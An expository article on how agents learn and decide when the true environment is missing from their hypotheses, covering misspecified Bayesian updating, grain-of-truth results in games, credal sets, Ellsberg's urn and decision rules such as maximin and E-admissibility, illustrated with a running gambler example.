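# Sets of probabilities and randomised choice when the true environment is missing from an agent's hypotheses

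## Why does it matter if the true environment is missing from an agent's hypotheses?

Bayesian decision theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, considers the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, revises those probabilities as evidence arrives, and takes the action with the best average result. The theory's strongest guarantees hold when one of the possibilities the agent considers is true. This is rarely the case outside games of chance, and the problem is worst when the world includes an opponent or anything else that reacts to the agent's reasoning. Statisticians, economists, game theorists and computer scientists have worked on this problem, and much of their work uses two ideas: representing beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and deliberately choosing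 at random.

### A gambler and a coin

Suppose a machine flips a coin once a round, and before each flip a gambler can bet a dollar at even odds on heads or tails, or pass. The gambler is the agent, and the machine is the *environment*, which determines what the agent observes after each action. A *policy* is a rule that fixes the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. "Bet on the side that has come up more often, and pass when the two are level" is a policy. A *hypothesis* is one candidate description of the environment, such as "the flips are independent and land heads 70% of the time", and the *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses the agent can consider. The gambler's class contains every coin of fixed bias, from never heads to always heads. The *prior* is how the gambler spreads probability over this class before the first flip, and here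 it is uniform.

After each flip, the gambler applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the weight of every hypothesis by the probability of that result under the hypothesis, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one. A head doubles the weight of the 80% coin relative to the 40% coin. Averaging over all the biases gives Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in N flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(N + 2). The gambler chooses bets by computing *expected utility*, the worth of each outcome weighted by its probability and summed. If heads has probability p, a one-dollar bet on heads has an expected value of 2p − 1 dollars, so the gambler bets on the more likely side and doesn't bet if p is exactly 1/2.

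### What a correct hypothesis buys

*Realizability* is the assumption that some member of the hypothesis class describes the true environment exactly. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it also gives that member a probability above zero. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the merging of opinions that applies to any such prior. Write P for the true distribution over endless sequences of observations and Q for the agent's. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. A grain of truth guarantees this, because Q is then a weighted average in which P has positive weight. Under this condition, with P-probability one, the total variation distance between the agent's forecast of the entire remaining future and the true forecast shrinks to zero. This distance is the largest gap between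 the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the result in textbook form, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) contains a proof that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

The theorem does not fully apply to the gambler, because a uniform prior over a continuum gives each single bias probability zero. If the true bias is 0.7, the long-run frequency is certain to be exactly 0.7, but the prior gives that outcome probability zero. The gambler's distribution over the whole future therefore never merges with the true one. The forecast for the next flip still converges to 0.7, by the law of large numbers. The theorem would apply in full if the gambler considered only fractional biases, such as 7/10, and gave each some positive weight.

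Even the full theorem covers only what happens under the policy that the agent actually follows, because P and Q are distributions over those outcomes. Merging therefore doesn't correct the agent's prior beliefs about actions it hasn't tried. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point to environments where one wrong action can mean a permanent loss. A Bayesian agent that suspects such a trap avoids it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the suspicion and can act badly for ever, even though the truth is in its prior. On its Bayesian reading, the theorem also concerns only the Bayesian's own beliefs, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes. The gambler would therefore be certain of learning to forecast well even with the wrong hypothesis class.

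### When no hypothesis is right

*Misspecification* is the failure of realizability. Suppose the machine produces heads, tails, heads, tails without end, which no biased coin does. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 after one flip, 1/2 after two, 3/5 after three and 1/2 after four, and it settles at 1/2. That matches how often heads comes up, and it is the best description of the sequence that the class can offer. But the gambler loses every bet it makes, because after every odd number of flips heads is one ahead, so it backs heads, and the next flip is tails. The advantage it wrongly expects after N flips, 1/(N + 2) dollars, shrinks as N grows, so with a fee of five cents a bet it would stop for good before the twentieth flip.

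Lasting damage results if the machine instead produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.

| Run just finished | Heads so far | Tails so far | Probability given to the same side on the next flip | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.600 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 6/9 ≈ 0.667 | 8 tails |
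| 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 11/17 ≈ 0.647 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 22/33 ≈ 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 43/65 ≈ 0.662 | 64 heads |

At the end of every run of heads, just before the coin switches to tails, the gambler gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3. At the end of each run of tails, the probability it gives tails is closer to 2/3 than the last time. More data never helps, and the losing streaks get longer. After the 16 heads the gambler loses 11 bets in a row before the totals draw level, and after the 32 tails it loses 21. Over the first 127 flips it loses 42 bets, whereas always betting that the last result will repeat would lose only six. The gambler also wins 78 bets, so it comes out ahead if it can bet at even odds on every flip. But a bookmaker who offers the bet only on the first flip of each new run wins the gambler's dollar every time. Those are the flips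 on which the gambler thinks its prospects are best, so a small fee wouldn't deter it from betting.

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution P, and no hypothesis matches P, Bayesian updating (under mild conditions) concentrates probability on the hypotheses closest to P in relative entropy. The relative entropy of a hypothesis Q is the sum over outcomes x of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which is how far Q's log-probability for an observation falls below the true log-probability on average. Probability concentrates on these hypotheses because each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the log odds change on average by the difference between their relative entropies.

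The hypothesis closest to the truth in this sense may not be the best one for the decision at hand. Suppose the machine now flips two independent coins each round, a red one that lands heads 90% of the time and a blue one that lands heads 60% of the time, and takes bets only on the blue coin. The gambler has two hypotheses. Hypothesis A correctly gives the red coin a 90% chance of heads but wrongly gives the blue coin 40%. Hypothesis B wrongly gives the red coin 50% but is right about the blue coin. The relative entropy of A is about 0.08 and that of B about 0.37, because A is right about the red coin, even though that coin doesn't affect the bets. After a hundred rounds, the odds in favour of A are typically above a trillion to one. The gambler then bets on blue tails every round and loses 20 cents a round on average, whereas betting according to B would have won 20 cents a round on average.

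Berk's theorem does not apply to the doubling runs, because the frequency of heads in them never converges. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel devised infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for such cases. Kosoy told Daniel Filan in an interview that guarantees for misspecified priors sometimes exist if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that its behaviour converges to a stationary distribution. She thinks realistic environments are not ergodic.

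### Why adding hypotheses does not close the gap

The gambler can handle a fixed sequence by adding its pattern to the class, such as "the flips alternate" or "the runs double". This fails if the machine contains a copy of the gambler's program, runs it before each flip, and shows whichever side the program gives a lower probability, or heads if the two are equal. Against Laplace's rule, this machine produces the alternating sequence again, starting with heads. If the gambler adds alternation to its class, it soon starts to bet on alternation, and the machine breaks the pattern. Every addition to the class changes the program, which also changes the sequence that defeats it.

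Kosoy told Filan that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is more computationally complex than any of them. An environment that contains the agent, or another agent as powerful, is therefore too complex to be among its hypotheses. She said Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) likewise say that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment.

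Vinayak Pathak had earlier doubted, in an online comment, that complexity alone is the obstacle. He imagined a learner trying to identify an unknown function that labels graphs (points, some of them joined by lines) with whole numbers. The learner has two hypotheses: the label is either the size of the largest group of points all joined to each other, or the size of the largest group with no two joined. No efficient method is known for computing either number in general. But the learner can ask for the label of a graph of n points that are all joined. If the answer is n, the first hypothesis is true, and otherwise the second is. The learner can therefore identify the true function without being able to simulate it. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the class as a whole.

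A respondent accepted the example but thought it mostly irrelevant, because outside contrived cases a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. The respondent thought it unlikely that anyone would find a class that people can write down, that an agent can learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. The example is also limited because the learner ends up knowing which function it faces but still cannot work out the label of the next large graph, which it would need to know to bet on it.

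### Players who model one another

The same problem arises in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, each replying optimally to their beliefs about the others' strategies. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the optimal replies to beliefs about that class.

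It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains the optimal reply to any belief over the class, but adding another strategy can easily break this property. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Leike and colleagues consider the class of strategies that cooperate until a set date, or until the opponent defects, and then always defect. This class has the property, but if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the optimal reply to some beliefs lies outside the class.

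John Nachbar proved that for many games no class of strategies can have four desirable properties at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) list them in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*: players learn to predict one another; strategies in the class remain in it after simple changes, such as renaming the actions; each player always has a nearly optimal reply within the class; and for every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one, also in the class, whose every move the randomised strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two pennies show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so any deterministic strategy has a simple variant that beats it every time.

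In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young published an example in which learning fails completely. They changed the payoffs of matching pennies by small random amounts. A rational player randomises in this game only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, which has probability zero after the change, so neither player randomises. If they learned to predict each other, one would exploit the other's predictable move, and the other would foresee this. With probability one, they never learn to predict each other and never reach equilibrium. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, at least one of the players must have lacked a grain of truth, even though both were perfect Bayesians.

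The most general positive answer so far uses *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself query the oracle. Consider a program that, like the contrarian machine, queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2 and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction because it may randomise when the true probability is exactly p. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

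Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class that contains every computable strategy and the optimal replies to every reasonable prior over the class. Nachbar's result does not apply to this class because some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart. Bayesian players with beliefs over this class converge to approximate equilibrium in known repeated games. In unknown games, players converge to approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting on it for a while. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea to agents that model a universe that contains them.

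Wyeth and colleagues present this as a solution, while Kosoy and Pathak consider the problem open despite the progress with oracles. Two limitations support the more cautious view. First, some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate one ever more closely, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is. Second, all the players must share the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The construction proves that mutually consistent beliefs of this kind can exist, but it does not give an agent on an ordinary computer a way to obtain them when it faces an opponent it has never met.

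An agent that cannot include the true environment among its hypotheses has two remedies. It can use weaker hypotheses, each a set of probability distributions (a credal set) that specifies some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered flip lands heads" places no constraint on the odd-numbered flips. The agent can also randomise. If the gambler picks its side by tossing its own fair coin, a contrarian machine that has copied its program but cannot predict the toss wins only half the time, and the gambler breaks even on average.

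## What does it mean to believe a set of probabilities?

A *credal set* is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions that an agent uses as its belief in place of a single distribution. Suppose the gambler knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. The gambler's credal set then contains one distribution for every chance from 0.3 to 0.7. The gambler doesn't assign probabilities to these chances, not even equal ones.

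### Lower and upper values

The *lower probability* of an event A is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set K gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest:

lower probability of A = min P(A) over all P in K

upper probability of A = max P(A) over all P in K

A distribution in the set that gives A its highest probability also gives "not A" its lowest, so the upper probability of A is one minus the lower probability of "not A".

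A *gamble* f pays an amount f(x) if the outcome is x. Its expected value under P is E_P[f], the sum over outcomes of P(x) f(x). The *lower expectation* and *upper expectation* of the gamble are the smallest and largest of these values:

lower expectation of f = min E_P[f] over all P in K

upper expectation of f = max E_P[f] over all P in K

The probability of A is the expected value of a ticket that pays one dollar if A happens and nothing otherwise, so the first two rows below also give the lower and upper probabilities of heads and tails.

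| Gamble on the coin | Expected value in dollars if the chance of heads is p | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket paying $1 on heads | p | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ticket paying $1 on tails | 1 − p | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both tickets together | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $1 bet on heads at even odds | 2p − 1 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| $1 bet on tails at even odds | 1 − 2p | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| $10 on heads, $4 on tails | 4 + 6p | 5.80 | 8.20 |

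The heads ticket is worth least if p is 0.3 and the tails ticket is worth least if p is 0.7. This is why the two lower probabilities sum to only 0.6, although one side or the other is certain to come up. An agent with a single probability always finds at least one side of an even-odds bet acceptable, because the two sides have opposite expected values. Here both sides have a lower expectation of −40 cents, so a gambler who judges bets by their lower expectation passes. (This is maximin expected utility, one of several rules for choosing with a set.)

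The interval for each event is only a summary of the belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes, separate intervals for heads and tails leave out the fact that the two chances sum to one in every member of the set. Even the lower and upper probabilities of every event can leave out something that matters. Suppose an urn holds six red, green and blue balls, with one ball of one colour, two of another and three of the third. Alice thinks all six ways of matching these numbers to the colours are possible. Bob has learned that the numbers of red, green and blue balls are (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) or (2, 3, 1). For both of them, each colour has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and each pair of colours has one between 1/2 and 5/6. But a gamble that pays nothing on red, $1 on green and $2 on blue has a different lower expectation for each of them. It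 is 2/3 of a dollar for Alice, whose worst case is three red balls, two green and one blue, and 5/6 of a dollar for Bob, who has ruled that case out. For this reason the mathematical theory starts from gambles instead of events.

### Why the set is closed and convex

A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members. A gamble's expected value under such an average is the same weighted average of its expected values under the members, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. Adding the averages to a set therefore never changes a lower or upper expectation. If the gambler thinks the chance of heads is either exactly 0.3 or 0.7, every gamble on the next flip has the same lower and upper expectations as it would if the gambler also allowed every chance in between.

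A set is *closed* if it contains every distribution that its members approach in the limit. If the gambler's interval left out its two end points, the expected value of the heads ticket could fall arbitrarily close to 30 cents but never reach it, so there would be no minimum. Adding the end points supplies one. The closed convex set is thus the largest of the sets that share the same lower expectations, and it can represent them all. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) state this as a theorem about upper expectations. The distributions whose expected values never exceed a set's upper expectations make up the original set exactly when that set is closed and convex.

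An *extreme point* of a credal set is a member that is not a weighted average of other members. The coin's credal set has two, at 0.3 and 0.7. Skulj (2022) notes that credal sets over finitely many outcomes are usually convex polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a triangle or a cube. The corners are the extreme points. Every member of such a set is a weighted average of the corners, so each gamble has its smallest expected value at one of them. An agent can therefore find any lower expectation by checking only the corners.

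Convexity causes a problem when independence matters. Suppose an agent is sure that two events are independent, and thinks that either both have probability 1/3 or both have probability 2/3. In the equal average of these two distributions, each event has probability 1/2 and the two happen together with probability 5/18. Independence would require 1/4, so the average contradicts something the agent was sure of. The philosopher Isaac Levi nevertheless argued for convexity, on the grounds that someone torn between two distributions should keep every weighted average open as a possible way to resolve the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes his argument as unclear and mentions independence as a further puzzle for it. An agent that uses only lower and upper expectations avoids this problem, but other rules of choice can treat a set and its convex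 version differently.

### Lower expectations as prices

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* made the term "imprecise probability" popular. It calls the lower expectation the *lower prevision* and interprets it as the highest price the agent will pay for a gamble. The *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. The gambler buys the heads ticket below 30 cents, sells it above 70 cents, and does not trade in between. The theory leaves open what the gambler does at exactly 30 or 70 cents. If the two prices are equal for every gamble, the belief is a single probability distribution.

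Rational prices must *avoid sure loss*, which means that no combination of purchases at those prices guarantees a loss. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives an example of prices that fail this condition. Jack, a game-show contestant, draws a ball from an urn. Prize A pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Prize B pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. If Jack pays €5,000 for A and €5,500 for B, he spends €10,500 and gets back at most €10,000, so he loses money whatever he draws.

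They must also be *coherent*, which means that the agent accepts whatever its other prices imply. Suppose Jack will pay €5,000 for A and €4,000 for B, and will sell B only for €6,000 or more. Buying A for €5,000 leaves him €5,000 up if the ball is green, level if it is red and €5,000 down if it is black. Selling B for €5,000 leaves him €5,000 up on green, level on red and only €4,000 down on black. The sale is never worse than the purchase he already accepts, so his selling price for B should be €5,000. For an agent with a buying price for every gamble, coherence amounts to three conditions:

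- the price is at least the smallest amount the gamble can pay;
- multiplying a gamble by a positive number multiplies its price by the same number;
- the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices.

The last condition is an inequality because one gamble can pay off when another loses. The gambler values the heads and tails tickets at 30 cents each, but values the pair at a dollar.

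Coherent lower previsions and credal sets correspond one to one. (With infinitely many outcomes, the probabilities need only be additive over finitely many events.) The credal set for a given list of prices contains every distribution under which each gamble is worth at least its price. If g, r and b are the chances of green, red and black, Jack's price for A requires g ≥ b, and his price for B requires r + 5b ≥ 4g. The resulting set has four corners. The last column of the table gives the value of a new prize, C, which pays €2,000 for green, €3,000 for red and €4,000 for black.

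| Chances of green, red, black | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | €5,000 | €5,000 | €3,000 |
| 1/5, 4/5, 0 | €6,000 | €4,000 | €2,800 |
| 5/9, 0, 4/9 | €5,556 | €4,000 | €2,889 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | €5,000 | €4,500 | €3,000 |

The smallest values for A and B are the prices Jack started with, and the largest value for B is the corrected selling price. The smallest value for C is €2,800, so Jack should be willing to pay up to that much for a prize he had never considered. Walley called this step *natural extension*. It gives a new gamble the lowest buying price that is coherent with the old prices.

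### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a choice problem that became the standard argument for sets of probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays one dollar if it wins.

| Bet wins if the ball is | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
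| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the colours, preferring red to black requires r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r.

The credal set contains every distribution with r = 1/3, b between 0 and 2/3, and y = 2/3 − b. Its corners are the urn with no black balls and the urn with no yellow ones. Ranking the bets by lower expectation gives both of the common choices. Red ranks above black, with 1/3 against 0, and black or yellow ranks above red or yellow, with 2/3 against 1/3. Adding yellow to both bets reverses the ranking because black and yellow always make up 2/3 of the urn together, so the unknown proportion no longer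 affects the bet that includes black but now affects the one that includes red.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pattern robust, but also cites experiments by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) and others which suggest that it is rarer than researchers usually assume. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have argued that the choices come from a habit of suspicion. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often has some advantage, and people may treat the urn as if someone could rig it. A game-theoretic model with a single prior can then produce the same choices, so the choices alone don't prove that people hold sets of probabilities.

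### Hypotheses that describe part of the environment

A credal set can also represent a description that covers only some features of an environment. Suppose the environment produces an endless sequence of bits x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and consider the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it", which places no constraint on the odd-numbered bits. The corresponding set contains every distribution over endless sequences that satisfies P(x₂ = x₁) = 1, P(x₄ = x₃) = 1 and so on for every pair. A weighted average of such distributions satisfies the same equations, and so does a limit of them, so the set is convex and closed. Among its members are:

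- the distribution in which the odd-numbered bits are independent fair coin flips, each shown twice;
- the fixed sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on;
- the binary digits of π, each shown twice;
- a sequence of pairs in which the nth pair is 1, 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts, and 0, 0 if it runs for ever.

No program can compute the last sequence, so no agent that runs on a computer could have it as a hypothesis of its own. The agent can still state the equations that the sequence satisfies. Kosoy made this point with a similar example in her interview with Filan on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI research. She said that some aspects of the world can be simple, while others are too complex for the agent or even uncomputable.

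The gambler can profit from this hypothesis without predicting the unconstrained bits. Let 1 stand for heads. Suppose the gambler skips every odd-numbered flip and bets a dollar at even odds that each even-numbered flip will match the one before. It wins a dollar on each pair under every member of the set, so over 100 flips its lower and upper expectations are both $50. If it also bets a dollar on heads at every odd-numbered flip, its lower expectation falls to zero, because the set contains the all-tails sequence.

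In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa) have the general aim of an agent that does well whenever its environment has some easily computed property it can exploit, even if the whole environment is too complex to model. For environments that respond to actions, a hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each policy. The agent still needs a true hypothesis, but a partial description is true if the environment satisfies its constraints, whatever else the environment does. However, weakening the constraints can lower the expected payoff that the agent can guarantee. The set of all distributions is true of every environment, but the lower expectation of any gamble under it is the gamble's worst payoff.

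### Why a probability over probabilities is different

An agent could instead put a second-order distribution μ over the members of the set. For a finite set, this gives each event A the probability

P*(A) = Σ μ(P) P(A), summed over all P in the set.

P* is a single ordinary distribution. If the gambler spreads its probability evenly over the chances from 0.3 to 0.7, the average is 1/2, and the gambler values a bet on the next flip as it would if it knew the coin was fair. The second-order distribution affects learning. After one head, the probability of another rises to about 0.527, whereas for a coin known to be fair it stays at 1/2. But an agent that maximises expected utility under P* cannot make Ellsberg's choices, because averaging over the possible urns gives black a single probability.

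Averaging also requires a choice of μ, and "spread it evenly" is ambiguous. The chances from 0.3 to 0.7 correspond to odds on heads from 3/7 to 7/3. If the gambler spreads its probability evenly over the odds instead of the chances, the average probability of heads is about 0.555 rather than 0.5. Jake Chandler published a general version of this argument in 2014, using a quantity and its reciprocal. The credal set is the same whether the gambler describes it by chances or by odds.

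For the paired bits, any average of the distributions in the credal set gives a definite probability for every odd-numbered bit. A contrarian machine can output the less likely value each time, then repeat it as the next bit to satisfy the hypothesis. An agent using the average would be wrong about the odd-numbered bits for ever, while the credal set makes no prediction about them.

### What the set represents

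Writers who use sets of probabilities disagree about what the sets represent. On the view behind *robustness analysis*, one distribution is correct but the agent doesn't know which, so it checks how far its conclusions vary across the candidates. Miranda shows that lower previsions can also be read this way. Many readers take the statistician I. J. Good to have held a similar view, that the mind contains a precise probability to which a person has only indirect access. The philosopher Katie Steele objects that this reading cannot justify Ellsberg's choices. If one distribution in the set were the agent's real belief, the agent's rational choices would maximise expected utility under that distribution, and no distribution makes both of Ellsberg's choices best.

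Levi thought that the belief itself could be indeterminate. An agent may know its own mind and still reach "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify a number. John Maynard Keynes had argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared, so that neither is greater and they are not equal. But Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between propositions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether he would have accepted sets of probabilities as a model of belief.

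The philosopher James Joyce argues that sets represent incomplete evidence better than single probabilities do. For example, one coin may have landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while another has never been tossed. The evidence favours neither heads nor tails for either coin, but there is much more of it for the tested one. A single probability of 1/2 represents both beliefs identically, whereas a credal set can be {1/2} for the tested coin and [0, 1] for the untested one. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how the agent learns, as with the shift to 0.527 above. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin. Joyce, who credits the idea to Adam Elga, describes the set as a committee whose members each hold one complete opinion that fits the evidence.

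However, the width of the interval is a poor measure of how much evidence the agent has. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which side a coin favours, the agent has plenty of evidence and still needs a wide interval. Sets are also harder to score for accuracy than single probabilities. A scoring rule for forecasts is *strictly proper* if a forecaster expects the best score only by reporting its actual belief. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule whose score is a single number is strictly proper for imprecise probabilities.

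### Are the end points arbitrary?

If saying that the chance of heads is 0.5 is falsely precise, giving an interval from exactly 0.3 to exactly 0.7 seems just as falsely precise. Replacing the set with a set of sets leads to the same problem. Jon Williamson concludes that an agent should use a single probability. He identifies a belief with the one price at which the agent would take either side of a bet. He argues that separate buying and selling prices reveal little about an agent's beliefs, because a cautious agent may refuse all but the most favourable bets whatever it believes. Mark Kaplan had already objected to orthodox Bayesians in 1983 that a person who names 0.8 only because someone demands a number does not gain a reason for 0.8 by doing so.

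The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends sets of probabilities on practical grounds. A model of belief should be only as complex as its purpose requires, just as a model of the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. Sets can represent suspended judgement and Ellsberg's choices, which a single probability cannot. This justifies the added complexity of a set, but doesn't require a further level. The argument is weaker if the set is supposed to describe exactly what is in someone's mind.

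A further reply follows from Walley's view that most such models are incomplete records of an agent's willingness to bet. A lower probability of 0.3 then commits the gambler to buying the heads ticket below 30 cents, but leaves open whether the gambler would also pay 31. A gambler who is unsure of the end point can lower it to 0.29 and make a weaker commitment. A single probability cannot be made more cautious in this way, because raising it makes the gambler more willing to bet on heads, and lowering it makes the gambler more willing to bet on tails.

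The seriousness of the objection also depends on where the end points come from. An interval from 0.3 to 0.7 is open to the objection if it rests on somebody's judgement, and lecture slides from the BFA Society (2025) list difficulty of elicitation among the drawbacks of credal sets. But in Ellsberg's urn, the end points 0 and 2/3 follow from the number of balls, and the set for the paired bits follows from the rule that the bits come in equal pairs.

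## How can an agent choose when its probabilities disagree?

An agent with a single probability distribution takes the option with the highest expected value. If it has a credal set instead, one option may be best under some of the distributions and another under the rest, so the agent needs another rule. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules, which give different answers even in very simple problems.

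### Five rules and one coin

Take again the coin whose chance of heads, p, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone offers the gambler one of three gifts. Gift f pays $1 on heads, gift g pays $1 on tails, and gift h pays 40 cents either way. The gambler must name one of them and has no random device to help it choose. Here are five rules it could follow:

- *Maximin expected utility*: take the option with the highest lower expectation.
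- *E-admissibility*: take any option that has the highest expected value, or ties for it, under at least one distribution in the set.
- *Maximality*: take any option, unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- *Interval dominance*: take any option, unless its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation.
- *Minimax expected regret*: take the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given outcome is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff that any available option gives in that outcome.

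I. J. Good suggested E-admissibility in 1952, and Levi developed it and added further conditions for choosing among the options it permits. Walley defended maximality, which the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively traces to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970. Minimax regret goes back to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage, who used it without probabilities.

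| Gift | Expected value | Lower and upper expectation | Largest expected regret | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: $1 on heads | p | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| g: $1 on tails | 1 − p | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| h: 40 cents for sure | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60 | maximin, minimax regret, maximality, interval dominance |

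A maximin gambler takes h, because 40 cents is more than the 30 cents that f or g might be worth. It chooses as if an opponent would set the coin's bias after seeing its choice.

E-admissibility excludes h. h is at least as good as f only if the chance of heads is 0.4 or less, and at least as good as g only if it is 0.6 or more. No chance satisfies both, so h is never the best of the three.

Maximality compares the gifts in pairs and rejects a gift only if another beats it under every distribution. Neither f nor g beats h in this way, because f is no better than h if p is 0.3, and g is no better than h if p is 0.7. Each of f and g is the best gift under some distribution, so all three remain. If the gambler could toss a fair coin to choose between f and g, it would expect 50 cents whatever the bias, and maximality would rule out h. Interval dominance also permits all three gifts, because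 the value of h lies inside the range for f and g.

If the coin lands heads, gift f pays the most, so the regret is zero for f, $1 for g and 60 cents for h. If it lands tails, the regrets of f and g are swapped. The expected regret of h is therefore 60 cents under every distribution, while that of f is 1 − p and can reach 70 cents. A variant of the rule measures how far each option's expected value falls below the best expected value under the same distribution. It also leads to h, whose shortfall is at most 30 cents, compared with 40 cents for f and g.

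Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, proves how the first four rules are related. Every E-admissible option is maximal, because no other option has a higher expected value under the distribution that makes it best. Every maximin choice is also maximal, because an option with a higher expected value under every distribution would have a higher lower expectation. Every maximal option survives interval dominance. An option with a higher expected value under every distribution also has a lower expected regret under every distribution, so the minimax regret choice is always maximal. With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility coincide.

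Interval dominance is the weakest of the rules because it ignores that two bets may depend on the same coin. In an example from Troffaes, the chance p of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected values range from 1.12 to 2.80 and from about 0.93 to 2.78. The ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both bets. But the first bet's expected value is higher by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is at least 0.02 for every p in the set, so maximality excludes the second. Interval dominance is useful as a quick first filter. With a hundred options, it requires computing 100 lower and 100 upper expectations, whereas maximality requires 9,900 pairwise comparisons.

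If the gambler learns more and its set shrinks, the three permissive rules never permit an option that they excluded before. If the set shrinks to one distribution, all five rules reduce to maximising expected utility. With wide sets, though, the permissive rules may exclude almost nothing. Williamson considers this paralysis a defect of credal sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that representing options an agent can't compare was one of the reasons for using sets. Such options differ from equally good ones because slightly improving one needn't make the agent prefer it. Suppose f paid $1.01 on heads. A maximin gambler, who ranked f and g equal, would now prefer f. A gambler using maximality could still take g, since it still doesn't know which way the coin is biased. Treating the gifts as incomparable may describe the gambler's opinion fairly, but the gambler still has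 to take one of them.

### The axioms behind maximin

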